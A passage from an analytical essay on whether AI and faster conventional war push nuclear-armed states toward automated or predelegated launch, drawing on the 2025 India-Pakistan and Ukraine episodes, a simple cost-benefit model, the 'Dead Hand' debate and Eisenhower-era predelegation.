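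Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green accept that AI may find some launchers but doubt that it can find all of them, keep track of them and deliver weapons to them in time. They criticize Lieber and Press for assuming that the attacker's sensors would keep working during a war and that satellite passes 24 minutes apart would be enough to follow launchers that hide and use decoys. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour covers 16 kilometers in 24 minutes. If the attacking missile then needs 10 minutes to arrive, the truck may be almost 23 kilometers from where the satellite saw it. A nuclear warhead can miss a truck by a few kilometers and still destroy it, but a conventional one has to land close by, so an attacker using conventional weapons needs to track the truck continuously until impact.

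Even very good tracking may not be enough, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, five launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 percent (0.95 to the 100th power). With a 99 percent chance per launcher, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 37 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the attacker needs about 99.9 percent per launcher. In practice the outcomes may not be independent, since one intelligence breakthrough might expose many launchers together and one jammed satellite might save many.

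Submarines are even harder to find, because radar barely penetrates seawater and navies mostly have to listen for them in an ocean that shipping is making noisier. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie fellow who gave the interview with Lalwani, said that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites that look for a submarine's wake. But an attacker has to detect the submarine, confirm what it is, locate it precisely and track it until a weapon arrives, which Horowitz and colleagues say can take hours or even days. Small underwater drones have weak batteries, short-range sensors and slow communications. The submarine's owner can also jam the sensors, destroy them, or play recordings of a submarine in other places. Since one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, an attempt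 to disarm the owner would fail if it missed a single one.

The Cold War gives some reason not to assume that missile submarines can stay hidden. Lieber and Press say that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this for a while, partly because Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz and colleagues say that today only Chinese and British submarines must pass through such chokepoints to reach their main targets, and that China also has land-based missiles that cover the same targets.

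A newer argument is that AI will change what an attacker can afford. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then put many radar satellites in orbit to find submarines and launchers, and many interceptors to stop any missiles that survived an attack. In Pimpale's example, the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. That example assumes a hundredfold fall, whereas the tenfold fall Pimpale expects would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

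Pimpale's evidence on costs is also weaker than the conclusion requires. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would require far cheaper production too. Pimpale thinks production would become that cheap because component prices also include a lot of engineering work. This is possible, but building the satellites and interceptors would take years, and rivals would see them being deployed.

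On balance, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green have the better argument about large arsenals. Their doubts about data processing are weaker now than in 2019, because AI has become very good at it, but their points about batteries, sound in water and flight time have held up better. SIPRI expects large and varied forces to stay relatively secure, but thinks the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as the states that might be most tempted to automate.

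### A false belief can be enough

A state may change its behavior even if nobody can disarm it. Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that an opponent's automation can undermine their deterrent may raise alert levels or delegate launch authority. Pimpale similarly expects that, long before anyone finishes building the satellites, states will shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning.

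Such beliefs could spread easily because a defender may fear a disarming strike that an attacker would consider too risky to try. Suppose both sides think the strike has a 10 percent chance of working. The 90 percent chance of nuclear retaliation deters the attacker, but the defender may still find a 10 percent chance of losing its deterrent intolerable. AI could therefore alarm a defender well before it made an attacker willing to strike.

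The defender also can't easily check whether its opponent can track its submarines. An opponent that has learned to do so will keep it secret, since the defender would otherwise change how it operates, and one that hasn't can't prove it. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. An American president probably wouldn't, but leaders in Beijing can't count on that.

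### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Two episodes in 2025 put nuclear-armed states under sudden conventional attack. In the first, both sides had nuclear weapons.

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. In about 25 minutes early on May 7, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losses without giving a number. Over the next two days both sides sent drones, and India attacked Pakistani air-defense radars. Before dawn on May 10, India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases. Pakistan attacked Indian bases that morning, and a ceasefire took effect in the afternoon.

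One of the bases was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India also struck an air base at Sargodha, near hills where outside analysts have long suspected Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. The Indian air force denied hitting the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in making India look reckless, but short flight times between neighbors make the claim plausible.

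India's strikes come close to what Posen and Acton describe. They hit conventional targets, damaged air defenses, and struck a base beside the center of Pakistan's nuclear command, but no change in nuclear alert became public. On May 10 Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear weapons. The defense minister then said no such meeting was scheduled. The announcement looks more like a signal to India and Washington than preparation for a launch. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior officer, told Reuters that neither side had moved toward nuclear weapons.

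This offers limited comfort because the fighting lasted four days, Pakistan wasn't losing territory, and both governments could claim success. An alert could also have stayed secret. Pakistan's public response afterwards was to strengthen its conventional forces. In August 2025 it announced an Army Rocket Force with its own command for conventional missiles. Pakistan already had battlefield nuclear weapons to counter an Indian invasion, and the new force gives it more ways to respond without them.

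### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The attack was over within hours, but President Volodymyr Zelensky said it had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. Operators steered the drones remotely, and the security service said some switched to AI guidance along a planned route after losing their signal.

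Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them, but the attack also damaged part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia no longer builds either type of bomber.

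Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use if an opponent attacks sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. After the attack, Russia moved bombers to other bases and fired a large salvo of conventional missiles and drones at Ukraine on June 6, but it did not use nuclear weapons or announce a higher alert. The attack was humiliating and expensive, but Russia could still retaliate against anyone because most of its long-range warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which Ukraine had no means of destroying.

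Earlier Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars, in May 2024, were arguably more dangerous because they threatened Russia's ability to detect incoming missiles. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons then either, but it revised its nuclear doctrine that November. SIPRI says the new text puts more emphasis on attacks from the air, explicitly including drones. It links this change to Russian concern about drone incursions during the war. Russia was also trying to deter Western governments from letting Ukraine fire their missiles deep into Russia, so drones can't be the whole explanation.

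Both episodes are evidence against the idea that a conventional strike on nuclear-related sites quickly brings a state close to using nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about a campaign that threatens all of a state's nuclear forces or its leaders, because neither India nor Ukraine attempted one. Machine speed also contributed little to either episode. Most of the speed came from surprise and preparation, as it did on the first day in Iran.

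### War plans, the spread of AI and political intent

Horowitz objects that losing a conventional war faster would not necessarily undermine deterrence, because nuclear-armed states' nuclear plans often already cover a war that is going badly, with leaders under stress and short of time. In the 1950s, for example, the United States planned to use nuclear weapons to make up for the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and its allies.

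The objection works well against the danger of defeat, which such plans were always meant to address, but less well if the war also damages the means of carrying them out. Horowitz concedes that shared conventional and nuclear command could put nuclear systems at risk even in a purely conventional war. A plan may also assume that the war will move at a certain pace. If it gives leaders three days to consult allies and issue a warning before any nuclear use, and the front collapses in one day, they must skip the steps that might have ended the war.

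AI could also make defeat less likely for the weaker side. Horowitz and colleagues observe that commercial companies drive most progress in AI and robotics, so the technology spreads more easily than stealth aircraft or jet engines. Weaker states might gain the most, feel better able to defend themselves, and rely less on nuclear weapons. Ukraine, for example, has used drones to catch up with a stronger opponent. But the American campaign in Iran depended not only on AI but also on satellites, tanker aircraft and decades of practice, which spread less easily.

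The cheap drones that help a weaker state defend its territory also let it attack a nuclear power's bombers and radars, an effect of the spread of AI that Horowitz and colleagues don't dwell on. A smaller gap in conventional strength could therefore make invasion less likely while exposing more nuclear-related sites to attack. Lieber and Press expect the gap in nuclear security to widen in any case, with the most powerful states able to protect their arsenals and weaker ones struggling to do so.

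Talmadge's *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) examines three Cold War cases and finds little support for the idea that new technology drives escalation that states would otherwise have avoided. Technology more likely transmits or amplifies the effect of something else, such as what governments want from a war. The May 2025 fighting fits this view, because India had owned missiles that could reach Rawalpindi for years before it became willing to fire them. The attack on the Russian bombers fits less well, because Ukraine had wanted to destroy them since 2022 but needed cheap, precise drones to reach so many at once.

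If Talmadge is right, AI will endanger a nuclear-armed state only if someone decides to attack its command systems, leaders or missiles. The state under attack has to infer the attacker's intentions from evidence such as which of its radars have stopped working, and the faster they stop working, the less it can learn about why.

### Separating conventional and nuclear command

One remedy is for a state to give its nuclear forces their own radars, satellites, communications and bases, separate from those of its conventional forces. An opponent could then blind the conventional forces without affecting the nuclear ones, and a mistaken strike would be less likely. An attack on a purely nuclear radar would still be alarming, but there would be fewer false alarms.

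Acton and his co-authors doubt that the main powers will separate their nuclear and conventional forces. Russia would find it expensive. China may prefer to keep its forces mixed, because an opponent who fears hitting nuclear missiles may leave the conventional ones alone. Separation would also be awkward for the branch of its military that operates both. Giving nuclear missiles their own bases and vehicles would also make them easier to find for an attacker who wants to disarm the state. Separation would reduce unintended damage to nuclear forces, but it would not help a state that fears a deliberate disarming strike, decapitation or defeat.

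The attacker could also choose to spare certain targets, such as early-warning satellites, suspected nuclear missiles or the national leadership. Sparing leaders would address the threat of decapitation, which separation can't do. But restraint would make the conventional war harder to fight, because the spared radars and headquarters would keep working for the enemy. Acton gives the example of the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops and would have to bring in reinforcements. To give them time to arrive, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems. Having more troops there already would reduce the need for such strikes, though Russia would find their presence provocative.

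Targeting software could help if it were designed not to recommend targets on a protected list. But Minab is a reason to doubt that such a list would be accurate, and compiling one requires knowing which sites are nuclear, which states rarely tell their opponents. Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan do exchange lists of nuclear installations every January 1 and promise not to attack them. The agreement mentions reactors and enrichment plants but not command posts or the air bases next to them.

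## When automation looks better than the alternatives

A state that fears for its missiles or leaders can change how it protects and operates its own nuclear forces without waiting for its opponent to show restraint. Automation is one such change, and the state has to weigh it against several older ones.

### What a threatened state can do

The safest option is to make nuclear forces harder to destroy, by reinforcing silos and bunkers or by hiding missiles on trucks and submarines. This is slow and expensive, and opponents may respond by building more weapons, but it doesn't make a mistaken launch more likely. Lieber and Press's doubts about hardening and hiding apply here, and Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, adds that the command system may be the weakest part. Press thinks that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, while its missiles,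 bombers and submarines give an attacker hundreds of targets. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that weaknesses in command undermine the assumption, made in much of the literature on nuclear strategy, that second-strike capability is easy to obtain.

A state can also disperse its missiles and bombers away from their bases when war threatens. Press points out that the ability to launch has to be dispersed with them, because otherwise an attack on a few leaders would still paralyze the force. Spreading that ability makes unauthorized use more likely. A sudden dispersal can also look like preparation for a nuclear attack, and might provoke the strike it was supposed to protect against.

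Raising the alert level lets crews respond faster, but it makes a false alarm more likely to end in a launch. Launch on warning increases that risk further, because leaders must act on sensor data alone.

Predelegation is partly a choice about timing. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them, and argues that every state gives up sole control of the ability at some point. Some states do so in peacetime, and others early, midway or late in a conflict. A government can therefore keep tight control for years and loosen it only once a war is going badly.

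Partial automation can help even if humans still decide whether to launch. Horowitz and colleagues note that it could get launch orders through when communications are damaged. Horowitz adds that uncrewed bombers or submarines might give a small nuclear power a more reliable way to retaliate, because they could stay out for months while crewed ones have to return to base. But nobody would be on board to notice if something was wrong.

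| Option | Speed of response | Surety of retaliation | Risk of mistaken launch | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harden and hide | No change | Higher if weapons survive, but leaders may not | Little added | Kept |
| Disperse | Little change | Higher | Some added | Weaker, as launch ability spreads |
| Raise alert | Faster | Somewhat higher | Higher | Kept, with less time to think |
| Launch on warning | Minutes | High if leaders and sensors work | High | Kept, with minutes to decide |
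| Predelegate | Fast even without leaders | High against decapitation | Some added, but a person still judges | Passed to commanders |
| Automate parts | Saves some time | Somewhat higher | Depends on the part | Kept |
| Automate launch | Fastest | High while sensors and links work | Highest, with no human check | Used up in advance |

The options also differ in how long they take to adopt. A government can raise alert levels or predelegate launch authority in an afternoon, but it can't build missile submarines or a trustworthy automated launch system during a war that may last two weeks. A state that wanted to automate launch because it feared a fast war would have to start years earlier, when it could also choose the slow, safer remedies. Once the war began, it could only switch on a system it already had or improvise one.

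Automated launch also suits only the simplest nuclear mission. Press writes that if a state wants to retaliate once against a fixed list of targets, its communications need to carry little more than the launch order. But Pakistan, North Korea and Russia may want to use a few weapons to stop a conventional war they are losing. To do that, they would have to follow the battle, know which of their weapons have survived, plan a limited strike, judge its effect and still be able to negotiate. A system that fires a prepared salvo can't do most of this. Press's argument also implies that these states may take risky steps sooner than others, because even moderate damage to their command could stop them from carrying out their plans.

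A state that loses confidence in every form of retaliation may also consider striking first. Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that could reliably track missile launchers and submarines would increase the incentive to strike first, and that automated decision-making or launch would make it worse.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Consider a state in a crisis:

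- q is the chance that the opponent attempts a disarming attack.
- s is the chance that the state manages to retaliate if attacked, with its present arrangements.
- s′ is the same chance with automated launch.
- V is the value its leaders place on retaliating.
- f is the extra chance of a mistaken launch that automation adds during the crisis.
- C is the cost of a mistaken launch, including the opponent's response.

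Automation pays only if

q × (s′ − s) × V > f × C

The left side is small because automation makes a difference only if an attack comes and the state would otherwise have failed to retaliate. But the system can launch by mistake in any crisis while it is switched on.

Suppose q is 0.02 and V/C is 0.1, so that leaders care ten times as much about avoiding a mistaken nuclear launch as about avenging an attack. A fairly secure state might have an s of 0.9, which automation raises to 0.95. The highest tolerable f is then 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If s is only 0.6 and automation still raises it to 0.95, the tolerable f is 7 in 10,000. Faster conventional war can lower s by destroying radars, cutting communications or threatening leaders, so a state that would have rejected a risky system may accept it.

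The result depends heavily on why s is low. If 95 percent of the missiles would survive but there is only a 63 percent chance that someone could order their launch, the chance of retaliating is 0.95 × 0.63, or about 0.6, and an automated order could raise it to 0.95. If instead the order would almost certainly get through but there is only a 63 percent chance that enough missiles survive, the chance of retaliating is again about 0.6, but a perfect automated order after the attack raises it only to 0.63, and the tolerable f falls to about 0.6 in 10,000. To save the missiles, the machine would have to fire on warning, before any explosion confirmed the attack, which would increase f. This supports the view that the threat of decapitation is the clearest reason to automate.

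So far the model has assumed that automation has no effect on the opponent. Its supporters mainly hope that it will deter. Suppose that being attacked costs the state as much as a mistaken launch, counting whatever comfort its present chance of retaliating gives, and that automation reduces q from 0.02 to 0.019. The condition becomes

(0.02 − 0.019) × C + 0.019 × (s′ − s) × V > f × C

For the secure state, the tolerable f rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Deterrence accounts for ten of those eleven and better retaliation for about one, even though the chance of attack fell by just a tenth of a percentage point.

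| Case | s | s′ | q with automation | Highest tolerable f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure state | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Threatened state | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 7 in 10,000 |
| Secure state, opponent deterred | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 11 in 10,000 |
| Secure state, opponent alarmed | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.021 | None |

The last row shows that the same effect can work in reverse. If automation alarms the opponent into attacking slightly more often, the state shouldn't adopt it even if the system never makes a mistake.

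Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the opponent believes. A state that keeps its system secret can't deter anyone with it, so it gets only the benefits in the first two rows of the table. Announcing the system may not deter opponents either, because, as Horowitz notes, outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. A state could claim to have switched on an automated system but leave it off, to deter opponents without the risk of a mistaken launch. Opponents know this, so they have reason to doubt real announcements too.

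### How small a risk is 1 in 10,000?

A state would also have to know f, and it probably couldn't estimate f with anything like the necessary precision. According to the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, US early-warning systems produced 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, and more than 5 percent of them, or about 11 a month, were serious enough to need a second look. To keep f at a tolerable 1 in 10,000 during a month-long crisis, an automated system could misclassify only about one in 110,000 serious false alarms as a real attack. The real requirement might be stricter, since a crisis would probably produce more alarms than peacetime.

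Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled the related risk that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch. They used fault trees, which break a disaster into combinations of smaller failures, and a standard model of randomly timed events. Their median estimate was about 0.9 percent a year, but the 90 percent range ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, a factor of 350. The systems they modeled had decades of operating history and people making the decisions. An estimate for a new automated system would presumably be even less certain, and it would have to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 7 in 10,000.

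### Other ways to make retaliation sure

A state should compare automation with its best alternative, because comparing it with doing nothing overstates its benefit. Suppose the threatened state first buys more submarines and mobile command posts, which raise s from 0.6 to 0.9. Automation can then add only 0.05 to s, and the tolerable f falls from 7 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Predelegation has a similar effect. If it raises s from 0.6 to 0.9 but adds a 2 in 10,000 chance of unauthorized or mistaken use, its net benefit is 6 minus 2, or 4, in units of C/10,000. Automation, with a benefit of 7, beats it only if f is below 3 in 10,000. The added risk from predelegation might be lower with trusted officers and much higher with untrusted ones, but an officer in a bunker can at least notice if cities that the sensors report as destroyed still answer the telephone.

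*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019) lists several remedies of this kind for the United States. It could build mobile command posts and backup communications, or equip the next Air Force One to refuel in midair so that the president could stay airborne for extra hours. It could also send submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort", a sealed order telling the captain what to do if the government no longer exists. The letter offers much of the protection against decapitation that an automated system would, because the leader decides in advance, but a person still has to conclude that the country has been destroyed, and has days to do it.

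These remedies are easier for rich states. A country with a few missiles on trucks may not be able to afford quiet submarines or airborne command posts, and Press expects the small mobile command systems of poorer nuclear states to be especially vulnerable. The states with the most reason to worry about s may therefore have the fewest safe ways to raise it, while predelegation and automation are relatively cheap.

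An opponent can also make automation less attractive. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Barrett and colleagues found that moving missile submarines farther from the other side's border, or lowering alert levels part of the time, would reduce the risk of inadvertent war. They wanted further analysis of the effect on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war. Baum (2020) summarizes a later RAND paper by Barrett that recommends visible changes to American forces to make them less threatening to Russia's second-strike capability. The paper also recommends that the United States do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand". In the model, an opponent that takes such steps raises s for the state that would otherwise automate, without that state having to give anything up.

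### Horowitz's thesis about confidence

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less risk it will accept from AI in its nuclear forces, because it gains less from a system that is fast but unreliable. The model gives the same result, but leaders act on their estimate of s, which may be much lower than the true value.

Horowitz offers suggestive evidence. The United States has secure forces, and its senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the core of the nuclear system. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz connects this interest to Russia's conventional inferiority and greater reliance on nuclear arms. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the countries also differ in politics and military traditions, and Horowitz calls the matter an empirical question for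 the coming years.

He adds that states can also be wrong about f. In his account, people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after early failures, and judge it accurately only with experience. In the first and most dangerous period, a vulnerable state might adopt a system because it underestimates the chance of a mistake. In the second, a state may instead refuse software that would have recognized a false alarm. His example of too little trust is the Union army in the American Civil War, whose generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.

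The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and Horowitz suggests that they might welcome algorithms that reduce the number of people between the ruler and the launch. For such a ruler, predelegation is a poor substitute for automation because it gives nuclear weapons to the generals most able to stage a coup. Singer (2026), however, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to hand such a decision to anyone or anything else. Both claims can be true, because a dictator may want machines that carry out orders without question and still refuse to let a machine give them. Retaliation after the dictator's death is a harder case, because either a machine or a general would have to order it.

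Horowitz gives two main reasons to doubt that even frightened states will go far in automating nuclear command. The first is that leaders want to control escalation, so they avoid tying their own hands. Automated launch would limit them severely, since it removes the option of absorbing a small or ambiguous attack and negotiating. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) treats tied hands as an advantage for a leader who wants to make a threat believable, but a state that only wants to be able to retaliate gains little from it. A system that leaders switch on only in a crisis would weaken the objection without removing it, because they would keep their freedom to choose in peacetime but lose it when they most needed it.

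The second reason is that militaries want their systems to work, and they test them. There are too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning algorithm on, so developers would have to rely on simulations. An opponent might also hack the system or feed it false data. Horowitz concludes that a military at real risk of decapitation might in theory be more drawn to fully automated warning, but that growing awareness of these weaknesses makes this unlikely in practice.

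Both reasons seem strong for a large, professional military with other ways to retaliate. They are weaker for a small nuclear state whose present system also fails the test. If the alternative is a 40 percent chance of being unable to retaliate, its officers might accept a machine that an American general would reject. Singer also expects a public outcry against any leader who proposed giving the decision to AI, and cites a figure that only 3 percent of Americans would trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". This political objection matters in the United States, but much less where the public would never find out. It also applies mainly to a machine that forms its own judgment, since a leader who orders retaliation in advance can still regard the decision as his own.

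### An American proposal and its critics

The best-known public case for automation came from the United States, the country whose forces make it least necessary. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin start from what they call "attack-time compression". They expect hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, and stealthy cruise missiles to leave even less time than ballistic missiles do. They suggest that a president might have at most six minutes to decide.

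They consider three other responses. The United States could build forces that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its opponents, hoping that the shared danger would lead everyone to negotiate. They find serious drawbacks in each and offer an AI-based system as a fourth option, but say that the shrinking time to respond concerns them more than the choice of remedy.

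They object that the first option means accepting many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders, before any response. But automated retaliation wouldn't save those people either, unless it deterred the attack or destroyed enemy weapons before they were fired. It would mostly ensure a response, and forces able to survive the first strike would also do that.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the system in more detail. Soon after taking office, a president would go through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would analyze warning data faster and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to a scenario and authorize the response without the president. The president could switch to automatic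 mode in a crisis and tell the adversary so. The proposal depends on this notice, because the system would have no effect on q without it.

To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they didn't. If three algorithms each mistook one false alarm in 100 for an attack, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only once in a million false alarms. But they would probably share some of the same sensors and simulated training data. If one false alarm in 1,000 contained a flaw that fooled all three, the combined error rate would be at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how many algorithms were added. Requiring agreement also makes retaliation less certain. If each algorithm recognized a real attack 98 percent of the time, again independently, all three would agree only about 94 percent of the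 time, and the remaining cases would need the people the system was supposed to replace.

Another difficulty is that the software would have to choose which presidential decision applied if an attack resembled none of the scenarios, or fell between a limited strike and an all-out one. That choice would give AI some of the authority to decide, which Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids.

The first article met mostly criticism. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the idea as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had attacked a straw man, because AI was only one of four options. He also argued that people make mistakes under stress, and that layers of safeguards have prevented nuclear errors without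 requiring anyone to be perfect. This is a fair point about accuracy, but an automatic system removes the last of those layers.

O'Brien's reply is more substantial because it disputes the threat itself. Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so leaders would have more time, though they might not know where it would land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten coastal cities but can't reach a command center in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could endanger Washington, but that has been true for decades. Some American missile submarines are also always at sea.

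Singer says hypersonic gliders can cut the time for a decision to single-digit minutes because they evade sensors until they are close. O'Brien's less pessimistic view seems closer to the truth for gliders on intercontinental rockets, since satellites would detect the heat of the launch even if radars lost track of the glider. A cruise missile fired from near the coast gives no such warning, so it supports Lowther and McGiffin's argument better than gliders do. But that threat justifies dispersing leaders and protecting communications at least as much as automating the launch.

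Their case rests on faster nuclear attack, and they say almost nothing about losing a conventional war, so it is weak evidence that faster conventional war creates pressure to automate. Lowther's later article is slightly more relevant because it attributes shrinking decision time to advances in "conventional and nuclear forces" and includes conventional cruise missiles among the threats to nuclear command. But it covers only conventional damage to the command system, not rapid defeat on the battlefield.

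O'Brien's last objection applies to both kinds of war. Lowther and McGiffin mention the computer champion at the board game Go, and O'Brien replies that a Go program always has the position of every piece. In a conventional war, the enemy would be deceiving sensors, destroying satellites and cutting data links before any nuclear attack began. An automated system would have to determine whether a radar had gone silent because of a nuclear strike, a conventional strike or a broken cable. A system designed to tolerate missing data might fail to respond to a real attack, while an ordinary air campaign could set off a more sensitive one.

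## What states did about the same fear before modern AI

American planners in the 1950s had to decide what a general should do if he lost contact with Washington during a war. Soviet engineers later tried to solve the same problem partly with sensors. Pakistan and North Korea have since faced it with far smaller arsenals. All four states feared that an enemy could defeat them in days or kill their leaders in minutes.

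### NATO and a fast Soviet advance

In 1949 most Western planners thought NATO's conventional forces were greatly inferior to the Soviet bloc's, according to *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*, by the alliance's historian Pedlow. NATO first planned to match the Soviet Union with more conventional forces, and a plan approved in April 1950 called for 90 divisions and about 8,000 combat aircraft by 1954. The allies never raised forces on that scale, and by 1954 they had turned to a cheaper solution.

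In the strategy paper MC 48 (NATO, 1954), the alliance's Military Committee expected Soviet forces to outnumber NATO's by at least two to one on the ground. It concluded that NATO could not defend Europe with the resources available unless it used nuclear weapons immediately, and that a delay "even measured in hours" could be fatal. The committee also worried that Moscow could decide at once and in secret, while the democracies had to agree as a group.

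This resembles the modern argument about speed, but the committee also feared a surprise nuclear attack. It expected the war to begin with one, perhaps with only minutes of warning, and considered a purely conventional Soviet invasion a "remote possibility". NATO hurried because of both dangers, so MC 48 doesn't show how far the allies would have gone if they had feared only conventional defeat.

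The remedy was to give nuclear weapons to the forces in Europe and train them to fight with those weapons from the first day of a war. The committee expected this to help the defender because an attacker has to concentrate its troops to break through a prepared position, which makes them a good nuclear target. Suppose one weapon disables every tank within half a kilometer, an area of about 0.8 square kilometers. If an attacker masses 400 tanks at 100 per square kilometer, five weapons can disable nearly all of them. If it spreads them to 10 per square kilometer, the defender needs about 50 weapons, but the dispersed tanks are much less likely to break through.

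The United States' stockpile of nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at 7,300 in 1971 and still held 4,000 in 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Removes Nuclear Weapons From German Base, Documents Indicate*. NATO (1957) reaffirmed that its forces should retaliate with nuclear weapons "from the outset" in a general war.

Forward deployment created a new problem because only the American president could release these weapons. If he could not be reached for a few hours, an advancing army might capture or destroy the weapons while their crews waited for his order.

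### American predelegation

President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this problem by authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, starting with air defense. US war plans called for thousands of nuclear weapons to stop Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). A crew trying to intercept a bomber might have only minutes to act, and in April 1956 Eisenhower approved the use of these weapons without a further order.

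A broader authorization followed in May 1957. According to Burr (2001), an archivist's edition of the declassified instructions, it let a handful of top commanders use nuclear weapons if there was no time or no way to reach the president. These included the commanders of the bomber force and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use this authority only in response to a major attack, such as a nuclear attack on the United States or a "major assault" on large American forces abroad, and only until they could contact the president or a successor.

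The instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery alone, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Of the measures in these four cases, this is the clearest example of a state loosening control over nuclear weapons because it might lose a conventional war quickly.

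Eisenhower had reservations about nuclear responses to conventional attacks and tried to keep the delegation narrow. In June 1958 he told officials that giving such authority to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out". He edited drafts to prevent anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation" and wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that the allies would find out and restrict nuclear use or expel American forces.

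The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, still heavily censored, contains part of the procedure. The commander had to prepare every possible means of communication in advance, and could assume that the United States had been attacked only after trying them all and establishing that communication was impossible. If the commander retaliated for a nuclear attack, the bomber crews had to know that they might be ordered to turn back.

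This procedure treated silence as evidence of an attack, which is risky because silence has other causes. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the United States has come under nuclear attack. An attack would certainly cut communications, but there is also a 2 percent chance that they fail for some other reason. If the line goes dead, the chance that an attack has happened is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34 percent. Trying several independent lines makes silence much stronger evidence. If the chance of all of them failing without a nuclear attack is only 1 in 10,000, the chance that an attack has happened rises to 99 percent. But a conventional war could cut many lines together, and then the extra lines add little information.

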